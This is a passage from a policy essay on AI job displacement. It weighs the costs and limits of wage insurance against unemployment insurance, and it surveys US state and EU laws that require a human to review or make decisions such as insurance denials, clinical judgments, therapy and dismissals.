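A tax on firms that replace workers with AI would put the cost more directly on those causing the job losses. OpenAI has floated taxes on automated labour, according to The Next Web. But tax officials, like benefit investigators, would have to decide which work AI had replaced. Marinescu proposes a tax on the digital sector to fund a small cash payment for everyone. Officials could collect this tax without examining any layoffs, but it would miss firms outside the sector, such as an insurance company that saved money by using AI.

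Workers and employers could also fund the programme through a payroll tax, as they do with other kinds of social insurance. At $5.6 billion a year, it would cost about $33 per person in the labour force. People might then see the benefits as earned, which could protect the programme from cuts. However, a payroll tax on employers would make workers slightly more expensive relative to software.

In the 1960s, some unions negotiated automation funds with employers. Equitable Growth describes one at the meatpacker Armour & Company, whose leaders learned from early failures how to combine retraining with relocation help. Such funds can act quickly and give workers a say in how the money is spent. But only a strong union can negotiate one, and few American office workers belong to a union.

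Whatever its source, the funding should grow when more people lose their jobs. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation.

### What would a million recipients cost?

Wage insurance for a million recipients would cost $5.6 billion at RTAA's average of about $5,600 each, spread over the two years or so in which they collect. TAA as a whole spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, mostly on training and extended unemployment benefits.

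At the current rate of displacement, the United States would probably have fewer than a million new recipients a year. In the latest official survey, about 680,000 longer-serving workers had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and moved to another at lower pay, or roughly 230,000 for each year. If shorter-serving workers fared about the same, the total would be around half a million a year. At RTAA's average cost per recipient, each year's new recipients would cost about $2.9 billion. These figures are rough because the survey misses pay cuts among people who didn't report their earnings or hadn't yet found work.

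An earlier estimate is similar. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005) put the cost of wage insurance for permanently displaced workers at roughly $3.5 billion, or close to $6 billion at today's prices.

If recipients are like those under RTAA, doubling the cap would raise the cost by at most 27%. Only the 15% who reached the maximum would gain. They collected about $10,000 each, which accounts for $1,500 of the $5,600 average. The remaining $4,100 would not change. If everyone who reached the old cap also reached the new one, the average would be $4,100 + 0.15 × $20,000, or $7,100.

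The cap matters much more if the program covers office workers with large pay cuts. The last column of the table is for a program with no pay limit, assuming a fifth of recipients lose at least $50,000 a year, like the marketing manager.

| Cap on total payments | A million recipients like those under RTAA | A million recipients, a fifth with very large pay cuts |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5.6 billion | $6.5 billion |
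| $20,000 | Up to $7.1 billion | Up to $9.7 billion |
| $30,000 | Up to $8.6 billion | Up to $12.9 billion |

With a $30,000 cap, almost half of the $12.9 billion would go to the fifth with very large pay cuts. Many of them would still earn more than the average recipient, so a higher cap favors better insurance for the middle class over help for people with low incomes.

It also makes the programme less likely to pay for itself. Each week that Ruth works instead of drawing benefits saves the government $500 and brings in perhaps $180 in tax, if she pays a fifth of her $900 wage. Under a $10,000 cap, her payments would pay for themselves if they got her back to work about 15 weeks sooner. With no cap, she would collect $15,600. The government would lose money even if she started at the clinic the day after her layoff, because avoiding the 20-week search would bring it only $13,600 in saved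 benefits and added tax.

RTAA could save more than it cost partly because some people may have searched harder for work and then not needed the payments. But a programme for all displaced workers would include many who would have found a lower-paid job just as quickly without it, and paying them would save nothing. Litan describes transition insurance, the plan published in autumn 2026, as affordable. A programme with a modest cap probably is, at least while displacement stays near its current level, but assuming in the budget that it will cost nothing would be unwise.

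### Would better unemployment insurance do more?

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening unemployment insurance rather than creating a new program. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and workers don't have to show why their employer no longer needed them. It also helps people while they have no wage. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

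Spread over a 20-week search, the same $5,600 would raise Ruth's unemployment benefit by $280 a week, from $500 to $780. She might well prefer that, because the money would arrive when she was struggling to pay her rent. But it would also give her less reason to take the clinic job. Marinescu says research has generally found that generous support discourages work only a little, and Anthropic cites similar evidence from the Great Recession and the pandemic.

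Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that the unemployment insurance system is not ready for job loss from AI. Confusing rules and complicated forms deter many eligible people from applying. The brief also lists the level and duration of benefits as weaknesses. These problems are reasons to repair unemployment insurance at least as much as to add wage insurance.

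A stronger reply is that even a perfect unemployment system would stop paying Ruth the day she started at the clinic, so it can't replace wage insurance. The proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, Marinescu and Horwitz and Moller all include both.

If a government can't afford both wage insurance and repairs to unemployment insurance, it should probably start with the repairs. They would help more displaced workers, including those who never find another job, and wage insurance would need the same offices and earnings records to work well. Repairs would also be useful even if AI displaced few people. That matters because, as Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues, uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for waiting.

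## Would wage insurance still work if many people lost jobs at once?

Wage insurance would still raise the incomes of people who found lower-paid work, but it would probably do much less to get people back to work. RTAA got older displaced workers into jobs sooner, but fewer than 3 in every 1,000 new unemployment claimants were eligible, so those who were eligible competed almost entirely against people without wage insurance. Employers didn't know who was eligible and had no reason to change what they paid. Hyman and colleagues caution that their estimates of RTAA's costs and benefits assume a programme that small.

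At the current rate of job loss, a programme for all displaced workers would cover about 2.5 million people a year. If AI sharply raised that number, many of the displaced workers would be applying for the same jobs.

### Who would have got the job otherwise?

Suppose wage insurance leads Ruth, the claims clerk, to take the clinic job a month sooner. If the clinic would otherwise have hired someone else that month, that person is still looking for work and total employment hasn't changed. Economists call this crowding out, and a study that follows only the people offered help won't measure it.

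How much crowding out occurs depends on whether employers create more jobs when good applicants are easier to find. Davidson and Woodbury (1990), in *The Displacement Effect of Reemployment Bonus Programs*, modelled cash bonuses for unemployed people who found work quickly, and concluded that the extra searching would create enough jobs to leave little or no net crowding out. But when the same economists simulated wage insurance in 1995, they found that job losses among other workers could almost cancel the gains. Those losses were spread over many groups, with each losing little, and their size depended heavily on one assumption.

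The best direct evidence comes from a French experiment with job-search counselling. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered counselling (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose which individuals got the offer. They could then compare job seekers who got no offer in areas with the programme to job seekers in areas without it.

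After eight months, 57 more people had long-term jobs among every 1,000 participants than among every 1,000 similar non-participants in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have reported that gain, but compared with people in areas without the programme, it was only 36. For every 1,000 participants, about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas received no counselling, and 48 of them missed out on a long-term job because of the programme. The net result was a loss of 12 jobs, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By twelve months, the participants' advantage had disappeared.

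The crowding out occurred mainly in weak labour markets, where unemployment averaged 11.0%. There, people without counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without the programme. In stronger labour markets, where unemployment averaged 8.2%, Crépon and colleagues found no clear crowding out.

Puzzlingly, the experiment found harm among men but not women, and the harm didn't clearly grow with the share of people who got the offer. That may be because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so even offering help to all of them changed competition for jobs only modestly.

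Wage insurance might crowd out fewer other job seekers than counselling, because it also makes people willing to take lower-paid jobs, some of which might otherwise stay empty. In *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, an episode of Fradkin and Benzell's podcast, the economist Ioana Marinescu accepted that a larger programme would increase competition for jobs, but argued that it would also widen the range of jobs people consider.

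The government gained about three and a half times what it spent on RTAA, so the programme could have crowded many other people out of work before it lost money. If those people paid similar taxes and drew similar benefits to eligible people, the programme would have at least broken even as long as they lost no more than about 70% of the work that eligible people gained. The French losses were larger than that, although the estimate is imprecise.

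### Would employers keep part of the money?

If the clinic cut its offer from $900 a week to $800, Ruth's wage insurance would rise from $150 to $200. Her income would fall by only $50, so she would have less reason to refuse. The clinic would save $100, half of it at the taxpayer's expense.

This can happen even if an employer doesn't know that Ruth has wage insurance. If enough applicants have it, the clinic will find that it can fill its vacancies at a lower wage. Receptionists who get no payments would then earn the lower wage too.

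Research on tax credits for low-paid workers suggests that the effect could be substantial. Jesse Rothstein used a simulation in 2010 to estimate that an extra dollar spent on the US Earned Income Tax Credit would raise workers' after-tax incomes by only 73 cents, because the credit draws more people into work and pushes wages down. Ghazala Azmat examined actual wages under a British credit paid through employers' payrolls and found that employers cut recipients' pay by about 30% of the credit, relative to similar workers who didn't receive it.

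Paying workers directly, as RTAA did, should prevent the kind of targeted pay cut that Azmat found, but it wouldn't prevent a general fall in wages for jobs that attract many displaced workers, such as front-desk work. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith modelled a large version of Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, an earnings top-up for people leaving welfare. In their model, recipients' wages fell and other unemployed people lost out on jobs. These effects substantially changed the conclusion about whether the programme was worth its cost.

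Employers would have less power to cut pay when they were short of staff. A minimum wage would also limit the cuts, though not for the mid-paid jobs that many displaced office workers are looking for.

### What if there aren't enough jobs?

If 100 people apply for 40 jobs, 60 will not get one, however hard they all search. Wage insurance can change which 40 people are hired, but it pays the other 60 nothing.

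RTAA's good results don't prove that wage insurance would still work if many people lost jobs at once. Its workers did lose their jobs during and after the Great Recession, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that it worked less well in places with high unemployment. But a few people with a stronger incentive to find work can do well in a bad labour market by getting to the vacancies first, and not everyone can do that.

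Job scarcity also changes the case for unemployment insurance. In the podcast interview, Marinescu argued that when there are far more job seekers than vacancies, it matters little if generous benefits make people search less, as is usually feared, because someone else will fill the job. Crépon and colleagues report that when Landais, Michaillat and Saez used the French results to calculate the best level of benefits, allowing for crowding out raised it by 10 percentage points of the old wage, and by another 5 in bad times. By the same reasoning, an incentive to return to work quickly is worth less when jobs are scarce.

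### Three ways it could go

The table shows three invented outcomes for 1,000 people who each lost a job that paid $1,200 a week. Wage insurance replaces half of the lost wage, without a cap, and everyone who finds work earns the same new wage.

| Outcome | People who find work | New weekly wage | Pay lost by the group, per week | Wage insurance, per week | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
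| Brief disruption | 900 | $1,050 | $255,000 | $67,500 | 26% |
| Lasting fall in wages | 900 | $850 | $435,000 | $157,500 | 36% |
| Persistent joblessness | 400 | $850 | $860,000 | $70,000 | 8% |

When joblessness persists, the group loses more than three times as much pay as in the brief disruption, but wage insurance pays out almost the same amount. Unemployment insurance pays out more as more people are out of work, at least until their benefits run out.

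Wage insurance is best suited to a brief disruption. Vacancies are plentiful in that case, so crowding out should be small, and employers who need staff can't easily cut their offers. The payments help people through the first years in a new job, while their pay may still be catching up. The 100 people without work still need unemployment insurance or training.

### If wages fall and stay down

AI could also leave most people employed but push down pay across many occupations. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a scenario with some of these features. In it, new jobs appear, but displaced workers struggle to find ones that match their skills, and all the extra income from higher productivity goes to the best-paid fifth of the population. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time,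 more than all the factory jobs lost to the China shock.

Dynan and colleagues include wage insurance among the possible responses, partly because it lasts longer than unemployment benefits. They also point out a fairness problem. Ruth would receive $1,050 a week at the clinic, while a colleague who had always earned $900 for the same work would still get $900. Taxpayers might accept this if workers had paid for the insurance through a tax on their wages. It would be harder to defend if so many former clerks wanted front-desk jobs that the colleague's pay fell, because she would get no insurance payment without having lost her job.

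The larger difficulty comes after two years, when Ruth's payments stop. Her income would then drop unless her clinic wage had grown by 8% a year, from $900 to $1,050.

Many workers in the RTAA study saw their pay partly recover. Those just too young for wage insurance earned an average of about $7,900 in their first full quarter back at work and $9,900 in the last full quarter that Hyman and colleagues recorded, within about four years of the layoff. Workers in the study had averaged about $11,900 before the layoff, so the gap closed by about half, although some of the improvement may have come from lower earners dropping out of work. If wages were falling across many occupations, workers would have fewer better-paid jobs to move into.

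A government could extend the payments, but the cost would rise quickly. Ruth is 52, and covering half of her loss until she turned 67 would cost $117,000. A rate that falls over time, like Germany's, would make her income drop more gradually but would not make up all of her lost pay. Retraining would help only if some occupations still paid well and had openings for her.

Ruth might also lose the clinic job. In the interview, Marinescu said that nobody can guarantee the new jobs will last, but that people could use the programme again if AI kept disrupting work. The rules would have to specify which previous wage counts. If Ruth's third job paid $700 a week, she would get $100 a week based on her clinic wage, but $250 based on her wage at the insurer. Using the higher wage for several years would protect people from a series of pay cuts. It would also make the programme less like insurance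 against a temporary setback and more like a long-term income supplement.

### If the jobs don't come back

In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI gradually raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the share of adults in the labour force by 4 points. They estimate that this would reduce the number of workers by 6%, or about 10 million people today. After thirty years, the economy is 35% larger than it would have been without AI, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth.

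They still include wage insurance for this scenario but add measures that don't depend on finding an ordinary job. The government could pay people to care for children and older people. This work needs little equipment, and many families can't afford to pay for it themselves. The government could also lower the retirement age to free up jobs, though this would help displaced workers only if they could do the jobs that retirees left.

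A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reach people who have no work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Even $1,000 a year would cost over $330 billion, more than a hundred times the estimated $2.9 billion for each year's new recipients of wage insurance.

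Marinescu would prepare for both possibilities with two tiers of support. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would help displaced workers while they moved to other jobs. Her Digital Dividend would be a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. Much of the existing American safety net requires people to work or look for work, so it is poorly suited to a lasting shortage of jobs. Starting with a small dividend would let the government set up a way to pay people before they urgently needed the money, but a small payment wouldn't replace a wage.

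Paying for all this could also become harder if income shifted from wages to capital, because a payroll tax would bring in less money just as more people needed help. Dynan and colleagues estimate that faster growth would still leave federal debt after thirty years lower than currently projected, by 49% of annual GDP. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if the government could tax the extra income at the average rate that the top fifth now pays.

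They also suggest that Congress could pass a law now that would start a programme like TAA automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level. That trigger makes sense for extended unemployment benefits but seems wrong for wage insurance, because payments would begin when vacancies were scarce and crowding out was most likely. Another of their suggestions, starting on a limited scale now and expanding later, suits wage insurance better and would let economists measure crowding out and wage cuts as the programme grew.

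### The people nobody hired

In a brief disruption, a graduate who would once have become Ruth's junior will probably find another first job. If wages fall for good, she may start at the clinic on the same $900 as Ruth, but she won't get the extra $150 because she has no old wage to insure. If there aren't enough jobs, wage insurance could make things worse for her by encouraging experienced people to compete for the entry-level work she needs.

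Some people might accept that trade-off, since a 24-year-old has more time to recover than a 52-year-old. But it would be a poor response to a slowdown in hiring that already seems to affect young people most.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could encourage or subsidise employers to coordinate on keeping junior positions open. Junior jobs also serve as training, but an employer that trains someone may lose them to a competitor. Many employers train juniors anyway because juniors do useful work while they learn. If AI takes over that work, companies may hire too few juniors and later run short of experienced staff. Unlike wage insurance, keeping junior positions open could help people who have never had a job, but a subsidy would work only if it paid for positions that employers wouldn't otherwise have kept.

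## Where does the law require a person, and to do what?

American laws mostly require a person for decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as denying a patient treatment or sending a defendant to prison. That person usually has to be a licensed professional or a public official. Hardly any laws require an employer to keep a certain number of workers, and governors have vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in self-driving commercial vehicles. The European Union's rules are broader, but they also regulate how organisations make decisions, not how many people they employ.

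### How much power does the person get?

Requiring someone to look at a machine's output is very different from banning the machine. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts recent American laws and bills into four groups by the role they give the person. The table shows one law from each group.

| Group | Law | Key words | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
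| Simple review | Virginia HB 1642 (2025), on criminal justice | "human involvement" | Have an official take part in each decision |
| Authority to override | California AB 1979 (2026), on patient care | "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" | Take reasonable steps to let clinicians depart from the software's advice |
| Independent human evidence | California SB 947 (2026), on discipline and dismissal | "direct a human to corroborate the decision" | Have someone check the case against the worker |
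| Reserved tasks | Illinois therapy law (2025) | AI may not "make independent therapeutic decisions" | Have a licensed professional conduct the therapy |

The groups for review, override and independent evidence contain only review rules. None of the four groups covers staffing rules, such as a requirement for a driver in the cab.

Khan's article came out in August 2026, before California Governor Gavin Newsom had acted on that year's bills. Both Californian laws in the table ended up weaker than their early drafts, so they fit their groups loosely. AB 1979 protects clinicians' judgment without explicitly giving them a right to override the software, and SB 947 doesn't require truly independent evidence.

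Some simple review rules require little. Kentucky's 2025 law on government use of AI requires human review only for some uses, depending on the risk. Some bills would excuse a business from disclosing that it used AI if a person had reviewed the document. Khan warns that even a cursory review could then be enough to avoid disclosure.

### Who may refuse to pay for treatment?

California's 2024 law SB 1120 lets health insurers use AI to process requests, but only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Dozens of states introduced versions of this law in 2025, according to Khan and Bernhardt's *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (2025).

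Washington's legislature passed its version, *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), with no votes against. Since 11 June 2026, the law has required private insurers and the state's health programmes for public employees to have a licensed professional make any decision to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. They may still use AI to approve requests under certain conditions, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

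Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, which prohibits companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make, "wholly or partly", a decision to refuse care. In Washington, AI can't be the only means of refusing care, so software can still recommend a refusal for a doctor to consider. A Texas insurer that did this would risk breaking the law, although it could still use software for administrative work and to detect fraud.

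A law like Washington's requires an insurer to send refusals to a doctor or other qualified health professional. If the insurer's software approves 850 of 1,000 requests, a clinician needs to review only the other 150. The law would protect patients from automated refusals, but Ruth, the claims clerk, couldn't do the reviews because she has no clinical licence.

### Can a nurse disagree with the software?

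Hospitals increasingly use software that predicts which patients will get worse or suggests a diagnosis. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that licensed staff can still use their own judgment when they rely on these tools. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), also prohibits them from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. AI may not direct unlicensed staff in such work either.

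A hospital could comply with AB 1979 by letting nurses go against an alert's advice and by not letting software make decisions that require a licence. The hospital could still automate reminders and bookings. AB 1979 doesn't expand the list of tasks that require a licence, and it doesn't set a minimum number of nurses.

The bill was stricter in April 2026, when it would have required employers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the state's hospital association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued for the hospitals that AI helps clinicians detect illness earlier and reduces burnout. The final wording requires a hospital to let clinicians use their judgment, but not to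 show that they did so in each case.

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have done more for nurses who disagreed with the software. It would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override the software when good care required it, and barred hospitals from punishing them solely for doing so. It would also have limited a defendant's ability to escape liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override a bad recommendation. Without such a limit, a nurse may take the blame for a bad recommendation from software that the hospital chose.

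Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would make the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, according to the commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Members of a California Board of Behavioral Sciences committee (2026) had worried that an earlier version might shield employees from accountability for their mistakes. Legislators then added that staff must still meet the normal standard of care. That seems a reasonable answer to the committee's concern, but it doesn't answer Newsom's, because someone would still have to decide whether an override was clinically sound.

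### Therapy

Illinois has one of the clearest rules reserving a task for people. Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy and barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public. It also prohibits professionals from letting AI communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

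A clinic can still use AI for scheduling, billing and records. If it records or transcribes a session for the software, it needs the client's written consent. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so an app that gives general advice on stress may remain legal.

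A similar law took effect in Rhode Island on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Nevada prohibits schools from replacing mental health counsellors with AI.

California's SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as AB 2575. He considered the restrictions too broad, partly because they would have required a professional to approve routine screening results directly. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

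Some laws that news reports describe as bans on replacing workers with AI only protect a professional title. Oregon and California, for example, prohibit companies from advertising chatbots as licensed nurses or other health professionals. A hospital could obey that rule and still give some of a nurse's tasks to software, unless another law required a person to do them.

### Teaching

Illinois prohibits community colleges from using AI in place of a faculty member as the only source of instruction. California passed a similar law in 2024, requiring the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person with the usual qualifications. Neither law limits class size, so a college could comply by having one lecturer supervise several hundred students while software does most of the explaining and marking.

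Teachers in California's public schools generally need a state credential, which software can't hold. This older licensing rule has much of the effect that a specific ban on AI teachers would have, but it doesn't limit how much a credentialed teacher can rely on software.

Texas legislators considered a much stricter bill in 2025, which would have banned schools from using AI to replace or supplement teachers in the classroom. A 2026 bill in Washington would have barred schools from punishing a student on the basis of an algorithm's prediction or score unless a person had investigated independently and considered the context. Khan places this bill among those that require independent human evidence.

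### Lawyers, judges and arbitrators

California's SB 574, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Lawyers who use AI must take reasonable steps to check its output and correct any mistakes. They must also keep confidential information out of systems that other people can access, and tell the court when they used AI on a document they submit. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it.

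Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) warns that the bill's ban on delegation could cover drafting advice or even researching which form to file. *SB 574 Advances*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, predicts instead that the ban will do little to stop lawyers from using AI as a tool. The bill's text favours the milder reading, because rules for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law" would make little sense if they couldn't use it for legal work at all. But the bill doesn't define delegation, so courts may have to decide how much drafting a lawyer can hand over to AI.

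Arbitrators, who settle disputes outside court, face a stricter rule and may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

In criminal cases, Virginia's HB 1642 requires human involvement in decisions such as bail, sentencing and parole. A judge may consider a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend but must make the decision. HB 1642 doesn't require the judge to gather separate evidence or explain why the prediction is right.

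### Drivers, docks and checkouts

Staffing rules have had the least success in becoming law. In 2025 the governors of California and Colorado vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed similar bills in 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reports that he also vetoed a 2025 bill to discourage automation of dockworkers' jobs in California's ports. Meanwhile, legislators in many states introduced bills to let companies operate driverless vehicles.

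A 2025 ordinance in Long Beach, California, requires shops to have at least one employee to watch every three self-checkout stands that customers are using. Unlike the laws on doctors, therapists and lawyers, it ties the number of workers to the number of machines.

### What SB 947 does

California's SB 947 is the broadest of the new laws, covering public and private employers of any size. It regulates how employers discipline and dismiss people but does not stop them from replacing workers with AI, though the bill's nickname, the "No Robo Bosses Act", could suggest otherwise.

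From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee may ask for a description of the personal data the system used. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to train the reviewers and document every review.

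Suppose Ruth's insurer is in California and its managers decide in 2028 to buy claims software and cut forty of its fifty clerks' jobs. SB 947 doesn't stop them, because people made that decision. But if the managers let a scoring system choose which forty clerks to dismiss, the law probably applies. A reviewer might then find that Ruth's score was wrong and save her job, but the company would probably dismiss someone else instead.

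An early draft of SB 947 would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. The reviewer may also look at personnel files or interview witnesses but doesn't have to. If a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, a manager who checks only the scanner's records could confirm the mistake.

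The duty to corroborate doesn't apply if the automated score isn't the main factor. An employer therefore has a reason to claim that its managers gave more weight to something else. SB 947 makes that claim harder to defend by putting the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system.

Legislators also weakened the bill in other ways, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They removed workers' right to sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" in most places, which probably excludes many app-based drivers whom companies treat as contractors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large company, although a court can also award punitive damages.

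Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. Another law he signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Like New York's notice rule, it may improve the evidence on job losses but doesn't prevent them.

### Europe's rules on human oversight

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissals and loan refusals would normally count.

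The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. European regulators have advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so a person who routinely approves whatever the system recommends doesn't satisfy the rule.

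In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee formally make the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that employers use to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output and stop them. The person must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

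These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

European law might not have saved Ruth's job either. The AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for health and life insurance, but not ordinary claims handling. GDPR might entitle a customer to human review of a refused claim, but an insurer could provide that with far fewer than forty clerks.

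### Union contracts

Unions have won similar rules by bargaining. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, AI-written text didn't count as a writer's work, and studios couldn't require writers to use AI. The contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bars port equipment that works without human involvement. It gives those workers some of the protection that Newsom refused to put into law for California's ports.

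Khan considers union contracts useful models for legislation because unions can consider how people use technology in a particular workplace. Contracts also expire every few years, so both sides can update the rules as AI improves. But the union then has to win the protection again, perhaps when employers need its members less.

SB 947 lets employers and unions opt out of its rules if their contract explicitly waives the law and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to get better terms, but a weak one might give up the law's protection for very little in return.

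### Could Washington overrule the states?

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws, so far with limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration has also threatened to withhold funding from states whose rules it thinks could stifle innovation.

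An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress hasn't passed a general law to override state AI laws, though technology companies continue to lobby for one. State laws that require a licensed doctor or therapist are probably safer from a federal override than new rules on AI systems, because states have long controlled professional licensing. A broadly worded federal law could still override these licensing requirements.

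Federal law already limits the reach of state rules on health insurance. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and a 1974 law on employee benefits generally shields their plans from state insurance rules. Washington's restrictions on automated refusals may therefore not protect a patient in Seattle with this kind of cover.

### Is the aim safety or jobs?

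Lawmakers justified most of the enacted laws on grounds of safety or accountability. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's insurance law, argued that only physicians should refuse care, because they have sworn to do no harm. The California Assembly's privacy committee, in its analysis of SB 574 (2026), cited a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on false AI output. The stated purpose of the Illinois therapy law is to protect people who seek therapy, and it does not mention employment.

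Officials sometimes cite job protection as an added benefit of these laws. When Illinois announced its therapy law, the state's licensing department said the law would also protect the jobs of thousands of providers (*Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 as part of a package of nine AI bills, though SB 947's purpose is fair treatment at work rather than job protection. Unions told Governor Newsom that his decisions on the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

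Other proposals are more openly about jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, told Bloomberg Government that much of its work, including its attempts to limit self-checkout, had focused on preventing displacement. The port bill was also meant to discourage employers from automating dockworkers' jobs. Supporters of driver requirements usually argue both that a driver might prevent a crash and that the requirement would keep drivers employed.

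Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, argues that bans on automating work ignore how often technology creates new jobs. He points out that cars put New York's carriage drivers out of business but created work for taxi drivers. His example would be stronger if it showed that the carriage drivers became taxi drivers. Ray would prefer incentives for training.

Supporters of reserved tasks also argue that some work is too important to leave to a machine, even when using one would save employers money. Khan and Bernhardt found that civil society groups, not unions, sponsored many of the bills requiring human involvement, which suggests that the bills appeal to more people than the workers they protect.

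As AI improves, rules that require a person for safety need a different test from rules that require one to protect jobs. If software became safer than an unaided doctor and human review added nothing, there would be no safety reason to require the doctor. A rule openly meant to protect employment could still be justified, but its supporters would have to explain why patients or customers should pay to keep those particular jobs.

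## Do rules that require a person keep people employed?

They can, but the number of jobs depends on how much work a rule leaves for people. For a rule about decisions, the arithmetic is

jobs kept = decisions per year × share that a person reviews × minutes per review ÷ minutes one person works per year

Suppose an insurer larger than Ruth's handles one million claims a year, each clerk works 1,700 hours (102,000 minutes) a year, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to decide a claim by hand. The last column of the table shows the clerks' total pay, at Ruth's old salary of $62,400 each, divided by all one million claims.

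| What a person does | Claims handled | Minutes each | People needed | Pay per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every claim by hand | 1,000,000 | 15 | 147 | $9.18 |
| Decides every claim, using software that gathers the facts | 1,000,000 | 6 | 59 | $3.67 |
| Approves every decision the software makes | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | $0.61 |
| Reviews the 10% of claims the software proposes to deny | 100,000 | 15 | 15 | $0.92 |
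| Approves those denials quickly | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | $0.06 |

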